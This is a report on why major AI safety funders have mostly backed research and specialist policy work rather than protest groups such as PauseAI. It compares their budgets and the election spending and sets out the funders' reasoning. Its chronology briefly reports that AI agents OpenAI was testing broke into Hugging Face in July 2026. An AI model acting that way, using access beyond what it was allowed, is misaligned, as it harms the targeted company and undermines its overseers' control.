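# Why large AI safety funders have rarely paid for protest movements and pause campaigns

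## The funders, the campaigns and the choice between them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, up to the loss of human control over AI systems or human extinction. Some people in the field do technical research on how AI models behave and how to constrain them. Others work on policy, such as what governments should require of the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", systems. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work. Much of the rest depends on a few wealthy donors and the grantmaking organizations that advise them.

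A donor who wants better AI policy can fund specialist policy work, in which professionals research and draft policy, brief officials and lobby them directly. Or the donor can fund mass mobilization, in which organizers get many members of the public to act together through protests, calls, letters, petitions or local groups. Large funders, those that give millions of dollars a year to AI safety, have mostly funded research and specialist policy work. Protest groups and pause campaigns (campaigns whose central demand is a halt or slowdown in frontier AI development) have run on small budgets from individual donors and a few foundations. Campaigners consider the large funders' choice a grave mistake. The dispute is partly about what moves politicians and partly about who the funders are.

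### Who holds the money

Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises donors rather than holding an endowment of its own. Most of the money it directs belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, who also chairs Coefficient Giving. For most of its history, the organization worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The story behind our new name*. Other donors have since joined. Coefficient Giving (2025) put their share at over $100 million for 2024, and Tuna put it at over $200 million for 2025.

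Coefficient Giving's staff recommend grants, and a donor pays for them. When a group goes unfunded, the staff may have judged it weak, or they may have liked it and Good Ventures declined, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. Asked about AI, Tuna told Stanford PACS that the money goes to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, technical and policy safeguards, increasing the number of people who can work on the subject, and journalism, which is the item on her list closest to the general public.

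The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. In 2025 Tallinn appointed twelve evaluators, who each estimated how much good an additional dollar would do for every applicant at each level of funding. Tallinn similarly specified how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could adjust the result. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. An applicant can get a grant through the strong support of a few evaluators, without a majority. For example, a panel of three evaluators recommended $504,000 of the $516,000 that Encode, an AI advocacy group, received, and the main panel of six recommended the other $12,000. For the 2026 round, with results due in the fall, the fund expected to distribute $20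 million to $40 million.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, both makes grants and campaigns in its own name. Elon Musk paid for its first grant program. Its wealth comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency in 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values the gift at $665.8 million, while other accounts put it nearer $500 million. Part of the gift serves as an endowment, which covered most of the institute's $46.2 million of spending in 2025. The institute refuses money from Big Tech and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. According to the institute's *Finances* page, a board of five, including Tallinn, makes the decisions, and Buterin has no formal or informal role. This seems true in practice, since Buterin has publicly disagreed with the institute's turn toward political action,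 as Ergin reported in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy* for a cryptocurrency news site.

Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give more than $1 million a year. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018 with early support from Open Philanthropy, and Michael Aird leads its AI grantmaking. Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* explains that donors can pay a recommended group directly or give to one of Longview's funds. Donors cannot direct or approve the evaluations, and Longview Philanthropy's *About* rules out gifts from frontier AI companies, their founders and their board members. One of the funds, the Frontier AI Fund, lists advocacy, communications, research and engineering among the work it supports. It had 18 grantees in its first nine months, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*.

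The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller and took a different kind of applicant. It was part of EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Donors of all sizes contributed to the fund, and managers, most of whom had other jobs in the field, chose the grants. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was a little over $40,000. The fund closed in 2026 because its managers preferred to spend their time on other work. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. According to *Closing the LTFF*, up to three quarters of the old fund's remaining balance goes out mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new pooled grant round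 whose other funders include Tallinn and Moskovitz.

A few donors account for much of this funding. Tallinn finances one of these funders, sits on the board of another and has joined Moskovitz in the new pooled round. Tuna and Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and a single gift from Buterin still sustains the Future of Life Institute. If two or three of these people share a doubt about protest, a campaign can lose access to much of the available money even if they haven't coordinated.

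### The campaign groups

PauseAI began in 2023 as a volunteer group and became a registered Dutch foundation in February 2024, according to its donation page. People now call it PauseAI Global to distinguish it from PauseAI US, a legally separate organization with the same aim and its own finances. Maxime Fournes is the chief executive of PauseAI Global, which supports national and local chapters. The British chapter has been among the most active.

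Stop AI, in the San Francisco Bay Area, goes further in both aim and method. It wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist associated with the group, began a hunger strike outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic and continued it for 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, then began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reported that the strikes drew press coverage but no response from either company. Trazzi went on to lead Stop the AI Race, which organizes marches on company offices in San Francisco.

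Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate and decide how AI should develop. In the United States, Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 to build a cross-partisan grassroots movement that could make AI safeguards matter in the 2028 election. Jon Warnow took over as its executive director in August. That same month, climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions launched Irreplaceable. It promises its supporters "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", but only the slowdown concerns existential risk.

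Two better-established organizations, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are easy to confuse with these. ControlAI is a nonprofit that began in Britain. MIRI, in Berkeley, worked for two decades on the theory of safe AI before it turned to policy and public communication. Both want to stop the development of superintelligence and argue for this in public, ControlAI through campaigns and MIRI through work including a bestselling book. But much of their effort goes into briefing legislators and officials. A funder can support either without paying for a march, and some have done so. MIRI, for example, received a grant in Tallinn's 2025 round.

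### What a pause would mean

All pause proposals target the development of new frontier models, and most would leave existing AI products alone. They otherwise differ a good deal, including in who is being asked to act.

The open letter that made the idea of a pause famous, in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It suggested that governments step in if the companies refused. PauseAI wants an international treaty. When it marched in London in 2026, it asked the heads of the leading companies to support a pause publicly, which PauseAI (2026) described as a first step toward binding international regulation. Humans in Control also says its ultimate aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

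Stop the AI Race has a narrower demand. It asks each chief executive to promise to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. This condition answers the standard objection that a company which stops alone hands the lead to a less careful rival. The promise requires nothing of a company until all the others have made it too, so a company that refuses needs a different objection. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a march in July because of that wording, and said he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) called the demand elegant. Stop The AI Race (2026) told prospective marchers that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said at Davos in January that he would be open to such a pause.

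But a promise that requires no sacrifice may achieve nothing. A chief executive can sign it expecting that some laboratory, perhaps in another country, never will. The commitments must be credible, so the Stop The AI Race plan includes independent auditors to check compliance. Even with auditors, the commitment would be voluntary, with no penalty for a developer that broke it. In September the group tried a public authority instead. In *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi called on the mayor and supervisors of San Francisco to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

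### Briefing an official and organizing voters

A briefing takes one well-informed person and an hour of an official's time, and the public need not know about it. The briefer explains a risk, answers questions and perhaps leaves draft language for a bill. The official gains knowledge, and the relationship depends on the briefer being reliable and discreet.

An organizer shows politicians that people who can vote for or against them care about an issue. This takes many supporters in the right districts, and they have to stay active for longer than one afternoon. If the effort succeeds, it creates a constituency, meaning voters organized enough on an issue that politicians expect to gain or lose support by how they vote on it. Opinion polls alone do not show that a constituency exists, because a voter can favor strict AI rules and still choose a candidate entirely on the price of groceries.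 Political scientists call the weight voters give an issue its salience.

The methods overlap somewhat. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes how, after a weekend event in Europe, several PauseAI supporters arranged to brief their own members of the European Parliament as constituents. The methods differ more sharply in who controls the message. A think tank's staff say what the think tank has decided, whereas people who turn up to a march bring their own reasons. In London, Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* found marchers worried about data centers' water use, the theft of artists' work and extinction, and those its reporter asked had not followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. To an organizer, this meant that the march had reached beyond the usual insiders. A funder focused on a particular clause of a bill might be less pleased.

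American law also shapes the choice, because its rules on political work depend on the type of organization. A 501(c)(3) is a charity under the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts to it, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely and do some electoral work, but gifts to it are not deductible. Many groups have one of each. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, has a separate Action Fund for lobbying, and Tallinn's 2025 round supported both. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give to them or coordinate with them. AI safety donors turned to super PACs in the 2026 elections. PauseAI Global is governed by Dutch law, so it is none of these types of organization.

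### Chronology

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute publishes the open letter asking for a six-month pause. PauseAI starts later in the year.
- **September 2025.** Reichstadter and Trazzi begin their hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- **February 28, 2026.** PauseAI and Pull the Plug lead a march past AI company offices in London. Transformer puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, against a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before; Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) records the coalition's demands as binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research.
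- **March 21, 2026.** Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Its event page lists 189 people as having gone; Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" outside Anthropic.
- **July 2026.** AI agents that OpenAI was testing break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. OpenAI concludes on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Stop the AI Race had marched from OpenAI to Anthropic on July 11, before anyone had made the attack public.
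- **September 2026.** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns and warns that AI could kill everyone.
- **October 20, 2026.** Irreplaceable holds a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress can set rules. About two dozen people come to the rally at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

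## How much money campaigns and policy groups have received

PauseAI Global says it has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, or about $200,000 a year over three years. This excludes PauseAI US. By the middle of 2026, the network had groups in more than 15 countries. Nearly everyone was unpaid at first, so the total understates the work that went in. Maxime Fournes worked on PauseAI full-time without pay for two years, mostly building the French chapter, before he became chief executive. The organization had a paid executive team only after a change of leadership in December 2025, so it was probably spending more than $200,000 a year by 2026.

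In June 2026 PauseAI Global announced that its money would last until October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive, which would keep the executive team and pay for two training conferences. With about $1 million a year, it would hire an operations director, a policy director, a fundraiser and two regional organizers, and fund new chapters, especially in Asia. With about $3.5 million, it would have five regional organizers and public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, and would run its first paid campaigns. Four months at the lowest budget would cost $100,000, which suggests it had roughly that much left.

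In an earlier, undated roadmap, PauseAI reported having about €90,000 in the bank and described what it would do with €200,000, €600,000 or more than €1.2 million. The €600,000 plan included a policy director, a post that still had no funding in 2026.

The October deadline fell during the group's busiest weeks so far. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning, when PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin. In early October Fournes was still speaking to the press as head of a federation in 17 countries, so the group had not shut down early. It is unclear whether donations also rose. New volunteers cost money before they bring any in, because somebody has to reply to them, train them and find them work. PauseAI Global had already said in June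 that people were arriving faster than it could take them in.

In late 2024, PauseAI US wrote on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, that its income had fallen short of expectations and it could cover its expenses only until the end of the year. It had three full-time employees: Holly Elmore (its founder and executive director), an organizing director who also lobbied Congress, and a new director of operations. Salaries cost $260,000 a year, overhead such as bookkeeping, software and insurance about $24,000, and events between $7,500 and $15,000. That makes a yearly budget of just under $300,000, nearly 90% of it for salaries. The quarterly protests, monthly flyering and monthly social events that the staff would organize cost very little in themselves.

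The group asked for $150,000 to cover its costs for the first half of 2025 and raised $100,000, enough for about four months. This was enough to keep it open but left little money for hiring.

Large funders have rarely paid for protest groups, but the Future of Life Institute eventually did. Its grant notice *PauseAI US* (2026), dated May 12, gives a recommended amount of $200,000 for raising public awareness and building community engagement. That is substantial for a protest group and would cover about eight months at the group's late-2024 costs. However, the institute had already published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so a grant from a funder that had not endorsed the idea would have marked a bigger change.

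### Set against the large funders

PauseAI Global's yearly average and PauseAI US's planned annual costs add up to just under $500,000. That is about 1.5 percent of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2025 round, and PauseAI Global's share alone is about 0.6 percent. These percentages would be slightly higher if they were measured against the fund's AI grants alone, since it also supports some work outside AI. The fund is also only one funder, and Coefficient Giving is larger.

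In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organizations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offered up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organization at scale, and more for exceptional teams with a strong record. The $2 million maximum is more than three times what PauseAI Global had spent in its whole existence. These figures are maximums, not grants already made, and the call was for technical safety and the infrastructure around it, so a protest group could not have applied with its ordinary program. Still, the offer is evidence against one possible explanation for the small budgets, that Coefficient Giving is unwilling to give large sums to young organizations.

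Funding for policy groups varies more widely. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, about 230 times PauseAI Global's average yearly spending. Encode received $516,000 in Tallinn's 2025 round, less than twice PauseAI US's yearly budget, though this figure excludes anything Encode raised elsewhere. The funding gap between a campaign and a small advocacy group can therefore be modest, though it is much larger between a campaign and an institution with an endowment.

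| Organization | Amount | What the figure covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Under $600,000 | Total since it began | 2023 to mid-2026 |
| PauseAI Global | $300,000, about $1 million or about $3.5 million | Yearly budgets it sought | June 2026 |
| PauseAI US | Just under $300,000 | Planned yearly costs | Late 2024 |
| PauseAI US | $100,000 | Raised on Manifund | Late 2024 |
| PauseAI US | $200,000 | Grant recommended by the Future of Life Institute | Published May 2026 |
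| Encode | $516,000 | Grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round | 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2 million | Spending | 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million | All recommended grants | 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million to $40 million | Expected grants | 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Up to $20 million | Seed funding for one new organization under Project Tailwind | September 2026 |

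The largest budget PauseAI Global asked for, $3.5 million, was about a tenth of Tallinn's 2025 round. The field as a whole could have afforded it, but it would have been a big commitment for any single donor except the largest.

Other organizations were short of money too. According to *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had trouble finding worthy applicants in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were even more good applications, many from groups that had outgrown what the fund could support. The evaluator admitted having no time to investigate every promising applicant and relying on rules of thumb. If a protest group received no grant in such a round, that is weak evidence that anyone objected to protest, because the evaluators may have chosen applicants they knew better.

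### What counts as mobilization

These ratios cover only groups that organize protests. Including every group that asks the public to act on AI would add much better-funded organizations.

On October 3, 2026, a campaign called Team Human began publishing videos by online creators, including the science presenter Kyle Hill, who asked their followers to sign a call for a global slowdown of AI development through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, which supported the campaign, put the creators' combined following at more than 300 million and said it would deliver the signatures to legislators. By any reasonable definition this is a pause campaign. It demands a slowdown, it wants a treaty, and it collects names from the public. It also had the support of an organization that received money in Tallinn's 2025 round. (The following is a measure of reach, and one person may subscribe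 to several of the channels. The number of signatures would be a better sign of support.)

The Center for AI Safety also ran a songwriting contest about life with AI, with $25,000 in prizes, and helped host a three-day retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, philanthropists and media executives. The prize money alone equaled an eighth of PauseAI Global's average yearly budget. A song contest may change how people feel about AI, but entering one doesn't require joining a group or calling a legislator. Team Human is closer to mass mobilization because it asks people to sign their names, though signing takes a few seconds and commits them to nothing further.

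The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is also hard to classify. Besides giving briefings and publishing, it has asked people to pledge to join a march on Washington that will happen only if 100,000 sign up, according to Astral Codex Ten. A grant to the institute's general budget could end up paying for specialist policy work or a very large protest without the donor having chosen between them. This makes the usual method of classifying grants by recipient rather unreliable. An organization that runs one march among many projects may spend more on mobilization than a protest group does.

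Advertising raises a similar problem. PauseAI Global had yet to run a paid campaign in 2026, but its older roadmap lists a Google Ads grant of $10,000 a month. Google gives nonprofits this grant as free advertising, so it cannot be spent on wages. If used in full, it would be worth $120,000 a year, well over half of the group's average cash spending. On paper, this makes Google one of PauseAI's larger supporters, although PauseAI has marched on Google's AI laboratory in London.

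Some of the money comes from outside AI safety. The Climate Emergency Fund, which supports disruptive but nonviolent climate activism, says more than a third of its support so far in 2026 has gone to groups planning campaigns around data centers and AI. *Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement*, a Common Dreams article that presents the fund's case, counts 833 active opposition groups in 49 states. Most of the concerns it describes are local and practical, such as higher electricity bills, scarce water and secret negotiations with developers. These campaigns can stop data centers that AI companies want, and the groups blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. But few of the campaigners are asking for a treaty on frontier models, and the article presents their work as a concern for climate philanthropy.

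If these groups count as AI campaigns, the movement is far larger than PauseAI's membership suggests, but it is still poor. Common Dreams describes it as running on almost no institutional money and lacking staff, trainers and legal help. This account comes from a funder urging other funders to join it, so it may overstate the problem. Still, it suggests that new protest movements may have trouble attracting foundations even when nobody involved is worried about human extinction, and that the AI safety funders may be less unusual than they look.

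Humans in Control operates through two legal entities, which makes its funding hard to classify. Its 501(c)(3) pays for public education, volunteer training, chapters and presentations, and its 501(c)(4) pays for work aimed at candidates. The same volunteer might give a talk at a library under the first and question a presidential candidate under the second. A total based only on charitable grants would leave out the candidate work. Humans in Control has asked particularly for money for the 501(c)(4).

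### The money that went into elections

The largest sums from people worried about AI went to elections. AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October 2026, according to an analysis reported in Axios (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). That is 80 times PauseAI Global's total since 2023. Because an American election cycle lasts two years, a fairer comparison uses annual figures. The election spending comes to about $24 million a year, roughly fifty times the half million or so for the two PauseAI organizations combined.

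Guardrails Alliance, which draws much of its support from technology workers, had raised $11.7 million between a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). Tomorrow Together, another new safety PAC, announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave a further $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco and a longtime advocate of AI safety laws. The last two figures come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a report on the October filings.

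These amounts can't simply be added together, because some are sums raised, others are sums spent, and money passes between groups. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), sends money to three affiliated super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican. One of those can then give to another super PAC, as happened in Wiener's race. A total of what each group announces may therefore count the same dollar two or three times.

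Anthropic's contribution is particularly hard to classify. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. The nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by the spring, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concluded that this money must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action had not named. The $20 million may therefore not belong in a total for election spending. It is also a corporate gift from a company whose business the rules would affect, so counting it with philanthropic grants would be misleading. It is still 33 times what PauseAI Global had spent.

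Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin reported that by mid-October 2026 it and its affiliated PACs had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Together these amounts make up about half of the initial sum. Part of the rest may have been pledged but never paid, since Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. The $28.4 million covers only Leading the Future and its affiliates, while the safety side's larger figure of $48 million combines many groups and individual donors.

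Fear of Leading the Future seems to have brought in some of the money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Axios that he began giving after he saw how much the group was raising. He wanted politicians to be able to speak about AI without expecting a rich opponent to punish them. Donors with that aim have a clear reason to fund candidates shortly before an election, but much less reason to pay an organizer's salary for years.

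Most super PAC spending doesn't count as mobilization under the definition used here, which requires organizers to get people to act together. Super PACs mainly buy advertising, which may change how people vote, but those people act separately and have no local group to join after the election. The spending would count under a definition based on goals, because super PACs, like the campaigners, try to make politicians expect to lose support if they ignore AI. Donors who were unwilling to build a constituency have spent quite heavily on some of the pressure a constituency is supposed to produce.

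A prediction market, a site where people bet on future events, has a question on whether activism of this kind will receive $10 million from effective altruist funders before 2030. PauseAI Global would need 50 years to spend that much at its average of $200,000 a year, or just under three at the $3.5 million a year it asked for. The answer also depends heavily on whether Team Human counts as activism, and whether the Future of Life Institute or an individual cryptocurrency holder counts as an effective altruist funder. Under broad definitions, the threshold could be within reach without any large funder changing its mind about protest.

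### Who gave to the campaigns

The evidence on AI campaigns is thin, but the one detailed record suggests that they rely on large donors, though protest movements often present themselves as funded by ordinary people. PauseAI US's transaction list on Manifund shows every gift to its late 2024 appeal. The twelve gifts totaled exactly $100,000, and one of them was for $90,000. The next largest were $5,000, $1,500 and $1,000, and the remaining eight, all under $1,000, totaled $2,500.

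The $90,000 almost certainly came from Greg Colbourn, who wrote on the same site that he had given one bitcoin, then worth about that much. He estimated that giving the coin itself, which avoided British capital gains tax, let him donate about 32 percent more. Colbourn urged others with at least a million dollars to give similar amounts, said he meant to do the same for PauseAI Global, and complained that the big funders were still overwhelmingly focused on technical work. Without his donation, the appeal would have raised $10,000, enough to run PauseAI US for about twelve days instead of four months.

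This was a single appeal, and PauseAI US later obtained its own charitable status and moved its fundraising elsewhere, so its donor base may have broadened since. The shortage of small gifts also doesn't prove that few people sympathized with the group. Many users of the Effective Altruism Forum apparently liked it, though few of them gave through Manifund. One contributor to the appeal, who wrote under the name Jason, increased his gift because PauseAI US was then ahead of every other group working on existential risk in a vote among the forum's users.

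PauseAI's French chapter comes closer to relying on many small contributions. It has more than a hundred paying members and pays its own staff, and PauseAI Global calls it self-sustaining. But a hundred people paying €20 a month would raise only €24,000 a year, so unless the dues are unusually high, some supporters must be giving much more. PauseAI Global seems to have depended on occasional large gifts. One reason it gave for wanting a fundraiser was that losing a single grant could force it to close.

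In Britain, Pull the Plug's organizers say their backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry. Formosa Deportiva reports that technology insiders fund several of the campaigns against AI acceleration. Some groups limit such funding. Humans in Control accepts gifts from employees of frontier AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. It asks for small recurring donations to broaden its base and larger multi-year commitments to support its staff.

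Candidates may also be getting money from small donors the campaigns want to attract. In September, Astral Codex Ten said that billionaires had covered most of the obvious causes in AI safety, and that small donors could help most by giving to partisan organizations and candidates, which cannot take certain kinds of institutional money. It also recommended PauseAI, but as something to get involved in rather than donate to.

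### Gates's appeal for grassroots money

Vael Gates, who founded Humans in Control and had since left its leadership, disagreed that the field's funding needs were covered. On November 25, 2026, Gates and an anonymous co-author published *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a roundup of the grassroots organizations. Gates argued that these groups had received very little charitable or 501(c)(4) money compared with the rest of AI safety, and that grassroots advocacy, along with communications work, was arguably the field's most underfunded area given its urgency and potential.

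Gates considered the timing of funding as important as the amount. New funding would help most if it came within weeks, because donors take time to move money and organizations take time to turn it into useful work. Gates also thought that a lack of money had made some groups timid. An organization that expects to run out of money may stop planning ambitious work, and funders then see that it has done little. If this is right, what these groups achieved on small budgets is a poor guide to what they could do with more money. This claim is hard to check, because a group with weak plans would offer the same explanation.

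Gates acknowledged that the organizations wrote most of the entries about themselves and that nobody independently verified the claims, and described many of the views as lightly held. Gates's history is a reason for some caution, though it also gave Gates direct experience of raising money for this work. The budgets support the narrower claim that protest and grassroots groups have had far less money than research and policy institutions. Calling these groups underfunded also assumes that another dollar would do more good with an organizer than with a researcher or a lobbyist, and the large funders have generally judged otherwise.

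## The funders' case for specialist policy work

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, has explained his side of that judgment. He shares much of the campaigners' fear, and wrote that he has believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose most of their power. He is more agnostic when he also gives weight to what other people think. He stressed that these were his personal views, since Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view.

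Muehlhauser argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples, which he qualified with "arguably", were the international network of government AI safety institutes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (then a draft), AI companies' safety policies, export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and some technical research. He granted that writing about AI risk had influenced many of these people years earlier, but he considered public argument only a small part of the work.

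He also thought that public argument would have limited effect while the evidence was unclear. AI had automated little of the economy, and its failures had killed few people. An organizer who asks voters to call Congress about a danger nobody has yet seen is asking them for a lot of trust. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 somewhat weakened this objection, though it was a computer break-in rather than a disaster with casualties.

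In the same statement, however, Muehlhauser called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would actually reduce the risk. He wanted people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to say so loudly and repeatedly. These views are compatible with funding specialist policy work, because wanting others to speak is different from paying them to organize, and a donor can also try to build political will among a few hundred officials and advisers. But if political will is the main thing missing, a funder needs some reason to think its money can't build more of it through public campaigns.

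Muehlhauser's list of successes does not provide that reason. Specialists had most of the money and years of paid work, so they would probably have more successes even if organizing were equally effective per dollar. The list also mixes voluntary company policies with export controls, which restrict the sellers of chips and equipment more than AI developers. The better arguments for his position are about how a funder can tell whether a grant worked and what happens when one goes wrong.

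### Results a funder can trace

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Muehlhauser wrote in 2020, begins with a policy success from 1991. The Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on preventing their spread, and Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report for it on who would control the arsenal. Carnegie's president then arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

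Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with the senators' staff, and within three or four weeks Nunn and Lugar had built a consensus among their colleagues. The resulting law paid for former Soviet states to dismantle weapons and secure nuclear material. By 2013, the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

Anyone reviewing the foundations' grant can trace its effects from the report to the meeting, the bill and the warheads. The effects of paying for a march would be harder to trace. If a senator supported an AI bill six months later, the march, a newspaper story or a colleague might have changed the senator's mind.

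Even in the nuclear case, being able to trace what a grant contributed to doesn't show what would have happened without it. The senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan when Carter briefed them, so the law might have passed without the report. Muehlhauser also picked this famous success in hindsight, and he offered it only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve.

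Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered technical governance, policy development, company policies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. It did not list public mobilization, although applicants could submit exceptional proposals on other subjects. Reviewers looked for a plausible account of how the project would reduce catastrophic risk, a record of similar work, good strategic judgment, and an awareness of what could go wrong.

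Several ordinary rules in the call would also have made it hard for a protest group to win funding, whatever the staff thought of protest. Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for unrestricted funding than for specific projects, and protest groups mainly need unrestricted funding for salaries. It discouraged new organizations with broad aims. It usually preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and wanted other funders to take anything smaller. PauseAI Global's average yearly budget was at the bottom of that range.

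But traceability can't explain everything the funder supports. Muehlhauser has said that most of its AI governance money went to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than to advocacy for particular measures. A scholarship may take ten years to affect AI policy, and nobody can be sure that the student wouldn't have entered the field anyway. Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based giving", accepting many failures in the hope of a few very large successes. It could in principle wait as long for results from funding an organizer.

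Specialists, unlike protesters, may gain credibility they can use later even when their policy proposals fail. In 2021, Muehlhauser advised people concerned about AI to spend years building credibility, so that they would hold useful positions when the most important decisions came. He expected technology and national security officials in a few countries, leading AI companies and perhaps some chip firms to make many of those decisions. If he is right, a fellowship that places someone in government has some value even if they change no policy for a decade. It has much less value if the decisions come before they are senior enough to affect them.

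### Whether the demand is right

A grant can achieve its aim and still leave the world worse off. In the 2020 account, Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty", because the funder doesn't know whether the effect will be positive or negative. His example was tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might shift development to countries with lower safety standards.

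In 2021, after hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser reported very little agreement on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A funder facing that disagreement would hesitate to pay for a pause campaign even if it were certain to succeed.

The uncertainty has narrowed since then. Open Philanthropy published an update with 12 US policy goals that Muehlhauser tentatively thought would improve the outcome. Still, others in the field continued to see a lack of strategic clarity. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) sent their *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people they considered knowledgeable and received 107 responses. They asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. A specialist might argue that a field that needs to ask about 53 goals is not ready to campaign publicly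 for one of them. A campaigner might reply that the field could go on compiling such lists until it is too late to use them.

Open Philanthropy's leaders held other views that fit badly with a pause campaign. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), chief executive Alexander Berger and president Emily Oehlsen wrote that they also supported work to realize AI's benefits, and that democracies should keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. They wanted regulation in proportion to the risk and were often skeptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. An international treaty that also bound China would meet the concern about authoritarian rivals, but a coalition as mixed as the one that marched in London would probably demand some rules that Berger and Oehlsen regard as excessive.

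Berger and Oehlsen also considered it crucial that AI safety keep the support of both American parties. This gives funders a reason to avoid any campaign that one party might come to regard as its own, though whether campaigns do polarize the issue is an empirical question. Their list of valuable work included good journalism and building broad public awareness of where AI is heading and what risks it could pose, but it did not include organizing the public.

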